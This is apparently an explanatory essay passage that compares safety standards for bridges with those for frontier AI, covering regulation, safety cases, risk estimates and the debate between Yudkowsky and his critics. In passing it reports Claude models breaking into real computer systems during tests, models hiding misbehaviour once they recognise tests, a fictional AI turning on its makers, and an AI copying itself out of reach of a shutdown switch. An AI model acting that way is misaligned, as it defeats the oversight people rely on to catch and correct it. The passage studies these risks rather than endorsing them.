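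Governments have less power over AI models than over bridges, at least in the United States. Congress has not enacted a general power to stop a dangerous model. The main proposal, the Frontier Act, was still a bill in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had also circulated a draft, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bridge owner has to close any bridge that cannot carry 3 tons, even without proof that it is about to fall.

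The European Union has gone further. Article 93 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. From 2 August 2026, the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine companies that refuse. Article 93 covers models on the European market, so it would not by itself stop a company from training a model elsewhere or using it internally. Separate duties for high-risk uses of AI will not start to apply until December 2027.

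### How specialists and outside graders see the gap

Engineers who certify aircraft controls and nuclear plants use safety cases for systems too complicated for a simple code of rules. In a safety case, the developer gives a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to outside challenge, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in this work, applied the tradition to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). The tradition requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they considered infeasible for machine learning.

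They advised trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered systems that can block dangerous actions, but they did not conclude that the work should stop. They acknowledged that this approach is limited because a guard often needs machine learning itself, for instance to recognize other vehicles in a self-driving car.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to the advice of other AI systems that had proved credible. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models improve.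 Each later argument depends more on the kind of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby found missing.

Anthropic's risk reports, with METR's reviews, are the closest current practice to this. Redactions limit how far anyone other than METR can challenge the reports.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades the companies on a wider range of practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute has a known position on AI risk, and the grades predate the developments of 2026, including the embedded evaluators. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence, which shows real progress in testing and disclosure but very little in learning how to control systems smarter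 than people.

### Putting the numbers side by side

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10 percent, a personal estimate that the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026).

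Taking exactly 10 percent and spreading it evenly over the ten years gives an annual risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 percent. The table compares this with the bridge figures and with a limit that Stuart Russell proposed in a comment on the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Russell wants companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, which he describes as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors.

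| Figure | Annual probability | Hubinger's estimate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Key Bridge, calculated risk of collapse from a ship strike | 1 in 340 | about 3.6 |
| Accepted ship-strike risk for a critical bridge | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| Design-code figure for a single member | 2.7 in a million | nearly 4,000 |
| Russell's proposed limit | 1 in 100 million | about a million |

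Human extinction would also be far worse than a bridge collapse. AASHTO allows a critical bridge only a tenth of the risk it allows a typical one, because losing it would do more harm. By the same logic, the accepted probability of extinction should be far below that for any bridge collapse, as Russell's figure is.

However, these are numbers of different kinds. The design-code figure is rough, but it is based on tests and a long record of real bridges, and two engineers using the same data and method will get about the same answer. The ship-strike figure depends on a model, and someone who thinks 1 in 340 is too high can say which of the five factors is wrong.

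Hubinger's estimate is a judgment. It can't be calibrated against past extinctions from AI, because there have been none, and no agreed method would lead another expert to the same figure. It also includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave over the decade. He considers current models low-risk, so most of the danger he has in mind must come later, which makes the annual figure artificial.

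The factor of 4,000 therefore does not measure how much more dangerous AI is than a girder. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be about equal to the accepted ship-strike risk for a critical bridge, and some 10,000 times Russell's limit. Skeptics who think the risk is close to zero have no calibrated rate either. Without one, a bridge could not open, because its designer has to show that the risk is below the threshold. Russell's demand for proof would put AI companies under the same obligation.

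## Objections to the comparison and the replies

Hardly any published criticism addresses the bridge sentence itself. Most critics respond to the premises behind it, especially the claim that developers must get smarter-than-human AI right on the first critical try.

### Technologies become safe through use and repair

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known objection in 2023. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that human-level AI did not exist yet, so asking how to make it safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

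In an interview with TIME, Yann LeCun answered Yudkowsky by name. He took Yudkowsky to believe that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw will take over as soon as somebody turns it on. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet and flying a thousand people across the ocean without testing it. He said that would be stupid and that nobody builds things that way. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. He expected developers to build objectives into AI that it could not violate, and thought designing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

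TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry survived every crash and could learn from it, and the dispute is largely about whether AI developers would have the same chance. LeCun and Yudkowsky agree that it would be stupid to put everyone on an untested plane. Yudkowsky thinks the first sufficiently powerful AI will do the equivalent, whatever its developers intend, because no test that puts fewer people at risk is close enough to the real thing.

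In May 2026 LeCun still considered extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). But the comparison with 1930 is weaker than it was, now that developers have systems that write software and prove theorems. LeCun could reply that these are the wrong kind of system. He told TIME that large language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines.

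Bridges have a history much like that of jets. Early builders put up a bridge and drove a chariot across it to see whether it fell. In an NPR story, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Henry Petroski, a Duke University engineering professor who wrote several books on failure, says that design by calculation began only in Galileo's time. Bridges still collapsed after that. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in high winds in November 1940, months after its completion. *No Success Like Failure*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts Petroski's example of the Point Pleasant Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio. Its engineers designed it in 1926 for cars weighing 1,500 pounds, but the average car had tripled in weight by 1967, when the bridge collapsed and killed 46 people. The cause was a crack an eighth of an inch by a quarter of an inch, in a link that inspectors could not see. The New York Review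 of Books quotes Petroski's view that one such failure can expose weaknesses that "all the successful designs may not even hint at".

This history is a problem for Yudkowsky's bridge sentence in particular. Engineers needed centuries of collapses to write the standard he calls "lesser", and they based even the target reliability index on existing bridges. A builder in 1500 would have failed that standard. If authorities had shut down every field that failed, nobody would have learned enough to write it.

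Yudkowsky can accept all of this, since his complaint is that alignment won't get the unlimited retries that science usually gets. *AGI Ruin* gives an example of an improvement that researchers found only with time. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function, although the far simpler max(x, 0) works much better. He expects the alignment methods people have at the first critical try to be similarly complicated and fragile.

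Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the idea of a critical try. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, were answering Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which divides AI development into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and his co-founders see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, where people can still notice problems and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 this way, by releasing them and patching what went wrong.

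Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, takes a similar view in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects "many shots" at getting safety right before a failure could end the world, though he thinks humanity could waste them all. He argues that an AI secretly pursuing its own goals would have to hide them perfectly for generations of models, and current systems "are not perfect at anything".

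Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the gap lies between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer", and that lessons must still carry over to that point even if it is approached gradually. The book's online supplement illustrates this with someone who is considering making a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country. Bob could first serve as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behavior there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, promoted from intern to manager to mayor, and he found it highly unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until the last promotion.

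In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the physicist Steven Byrnes says the speed of progress is irrelevant. If someone fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large does not show that the next will be safe.

Physicists settled that question before they detonated a bomb. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* uses the bomb and the bridge to argue for optimism, because engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times if the blueprints are good enough. Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time in the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand. So people who understand what they are building can succeed on the first try. Yudkowsky would agree, and the essay concedes his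 main worry, that somebody will build AGI before the blueprints are ready.

A gap isn't necessarily dangerous to cross. A commenter on Barak's post said that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that this gap is worse, and theirs is that once the AI has crossed it, the AI has an option it never had before and knows it.

It is much less clear whether people would get a warning first. One proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is to audit a model repeatedly during training. If the auditors see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. This repeats the bridge builders' cycle of failure and repair in the laboratory, but it works only on problems that the audits can detect. A co-author of a study of scheming that Barak cited expects observed misbehavior to fall toward zero as models get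 better at recognizing tests, and expects that decline to look like progress. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 fit both views. The failures were survivable and Anthropic's staff found them, as Barak would predict, but some took months to find.

The list of technologies that LeCun and the Mechanize founders rely on also has survivorship bias. It includes cars, planes and electricity because they turned out well, and leaves out passenger airships and leaded gasoline because people gave up on them, so it can't show how often new technologies become safe. Pointing this out removes a reason for confidence but doesn't give any reason for alarm. Barak complains that the book does the opposite, describing accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentioning the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back.

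Barnett and his co-founders also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some arguments about future AI have to be logical, because the behavior in question won't appear until systems are very capable. That is fair, but it leaves the theory without the checks that a bridge designer's theory has to pass. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open. One is what happens before the first superhuman AI, and this disagreement depends mostly on the answer to it. If dangerous tendencies show up while failures are still survivable, and developers fix the causes instead of the symptoms, AI can become safe the way bridges did.

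### Specifying a general intelligence

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought that people worried about extinction should behave more like engineers. On Twitter in 2021, he described their wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices as "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of the behavior and error tolerances for each area of use. OpenAI's Model Spec has since partly met this request.

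Byrnes, who counts himself among the people Achiam was criticizing, replied that engineers at his old firm knew exactly what a device was supposed to do in every situation that mattered. For example, a sensor had to report measurements at a set interval of milliseconds, with noise below a stated limit. The engineers also had a model that predicted the device's performance from its parts, and designed tests to produce large amounts of data as well as a pass or a fail. If the data differed from the prediction, the model had left something out. Similarly, he says a bridge must not fall, or sway more than a certain amount under a given traffic load and wind.

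He then asks what the specification would be for an AGI that does what Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because he and his employees only came up with the idea years later. People would pay for such an AGI because they can't write down in advance what it should do.

Byrnes still thinks AGI needs standard engineering practices. He considers them "the bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation, and he thinks the task is hopeless without them. He guesses that a specification for AGI would have to describe the system's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to write one. He and Achiam agree that the field needs this kind of rigor, but they disagree about whether a long list of behaviors is a step toward it.

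Several commenters on Byrnes's post looked for a middle position. One suggested specifying only what the AGI must not do, starting with existing law. Byrnes had already considered this idea. An AGI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list needs only one entry, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to guarantee that either.

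Another commenter offered a better version, taken from Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers specify the outcomes they cannot accept, then the states that could lead to them. If lightning must never strike a device, they count leaving it outdoors in a thunderstorm as a failure, even if lightning doesn't strike it. Someone else proposed a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data center. A switch is simple enough for engineers to specify and test like part of a bridge, but it helps only if people realize in time that they should use it and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere.

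The other middle position is to aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 percent of the time. The commenter who proposed it compared this to vehicle engineering, which is useful even though it doesn't solve every problem that vehicles cause. Byrnes answered with the example of a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers an hour. It might work 99.99 percent of the time there and hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. This distribution shift occurs even with a single car and no traffic or other complications. Byrnes calls the car reliable but not robust. To trust it in the rain without testing it there, an engineer has to understand it well enough to predict how cold and water will affect it. Bridge designers routinely make such predictions about storms that none of their bridges have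 been through.

Another suggestion was that redundancy could help. If 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data center are aligned, engineers might be able to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, as they do elsewhere. Bridges with parallel girders work this way, as long as the girders don't all fail at once. But copies of one model have the same training and may well share the same flaw, so they could all fail in the same situation.

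One objection is that a specification is the wrong demand, since no one could specify a surgeon or the founder of a company either. Society instead trains people, makes them liable, and dismisses or jails them when they do harm. This works tolerably well because no single person can overpower everyone else. The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply a bridge code to a general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a general intelligence is safe without one. Anyone who expects AI to stay weak enough for people to stop can reasonably accept the looser standard that applies to people, but Yudkowsky expects AI to become too powerful to stop.

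### Opening a bridge and studying bridges

The most literal objection, which no critic seems to have published, is that bridge rules apply only when someone wants to build a bridge and open it to traffic. Anyone may study bridges, simulate them or load a girder in a laboratory until it breaks. By analogy, an AI company that failed the standard would have to keep its model off the market, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but could continue its research.

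Yudkowsky would answer that training is already dangerous. The moratorium in his essay covers large training runs, not just the release of the resulting models, and he thinks a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, AI development puts the public at risk before anything is released, as if people were already on the bridge while the company was building it.

Bridges can also kill people before they open. In 1907, a cantilever bridge over the St. Lawrence River at Quebec collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers (East Alton Rotary, *Learning from Failure*, 2012). The design engineer had miscalculated the structure's weight, and the engineer on site did not heed warnings that the steel was overstressed. Still, the collapse endangered only the people on the structure, and the objection holds only if the danger from developing AI is similarly confined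 to the laboratory.

The evidence on this is mixed. Claude broke into real computer systems during tests, so a model does not have to be on sale to reach them. Barak rejects the idea of a single critical moment, but he calls it risky for a company without competitors to use powerful models only internally. He is much less worried about training itself. In the book's story, an AI called Sable turns on its makers after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak does not believe an alignment technique can work one day and fail completely after a run like that.

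The distinction narrows the claim about "the entire field" even if Yudkowsky is right about training. His proposed limit on computing power would stop the large training runs, which are most of what the leading companies mean by building AGI, but people could still do theory or study small models. How much a bridge-like rule should stop beyond deployment depends on whether developers can contain a model before they know what it can do.

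### The cost of delay

Engineers don't decide alone how safe a bridge should be. Petroski told NPR that "safe" is "a societal term" and not strictly an engineering one, and that engineers asked for a safe bridge will ask what the client means. The answer depends partly on what people would give up for more safety. A commenter on Byrnes's post who had worked on large computing systems observed that each step beyond about 99.9 percent reliability requires far greater sacrifices than the last, in features and speed of change as well as money. Yudkowsky's sentence covers only the risk, so a critic can fairly ask about the benefits.

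The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work introduced many people to the risk from superintelligence, makes the fullest case that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", namely aging and disease, rather than to Russian roulette. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

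Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would raise this to 1,400 years. If p is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for safety improving over time, for people caring less about distant years and for differences in quality of life. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

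The result depends heavily on whose interests are counted. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only what happens to particular people, here those already alive. On that view, extinction deprives about eight billion people of the rest of their lives, but the absence of future generations does not count as a loss. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out the perspective of minimizing extinction risk, and that anyone deciding on the best timeline all things considered would have to take other factors into account.

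Even people alive today may not want what the calculation recommends. A reader of the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post objected that they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. The reader also objected to the surgery comparison because a patient decides whether to have an operation, while in Bostrom's analysis a planner decides for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position a form of accelerationism that he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

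A bridge authority can trade lives against money because the loss is limited and society survives to revise the choice. After an extinction, nobody would be left to lower the accepted risk. LeCun, who thinks the benefits of AI are overwhelming, rejects the belief that the risk is existential, but he conceded to TIME that for people who hold it, "the trade-off is not a trade-off".

Bostrom's argument is also weaker against a bridge-like standard than against an indefinite ban. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, roughly as a finished bridge is inspected before it opens. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Yudkowsky would reply that a pause after AGI exists comes too late, so they again disagree about whether people can safely build AGI before they know it is safe to use.
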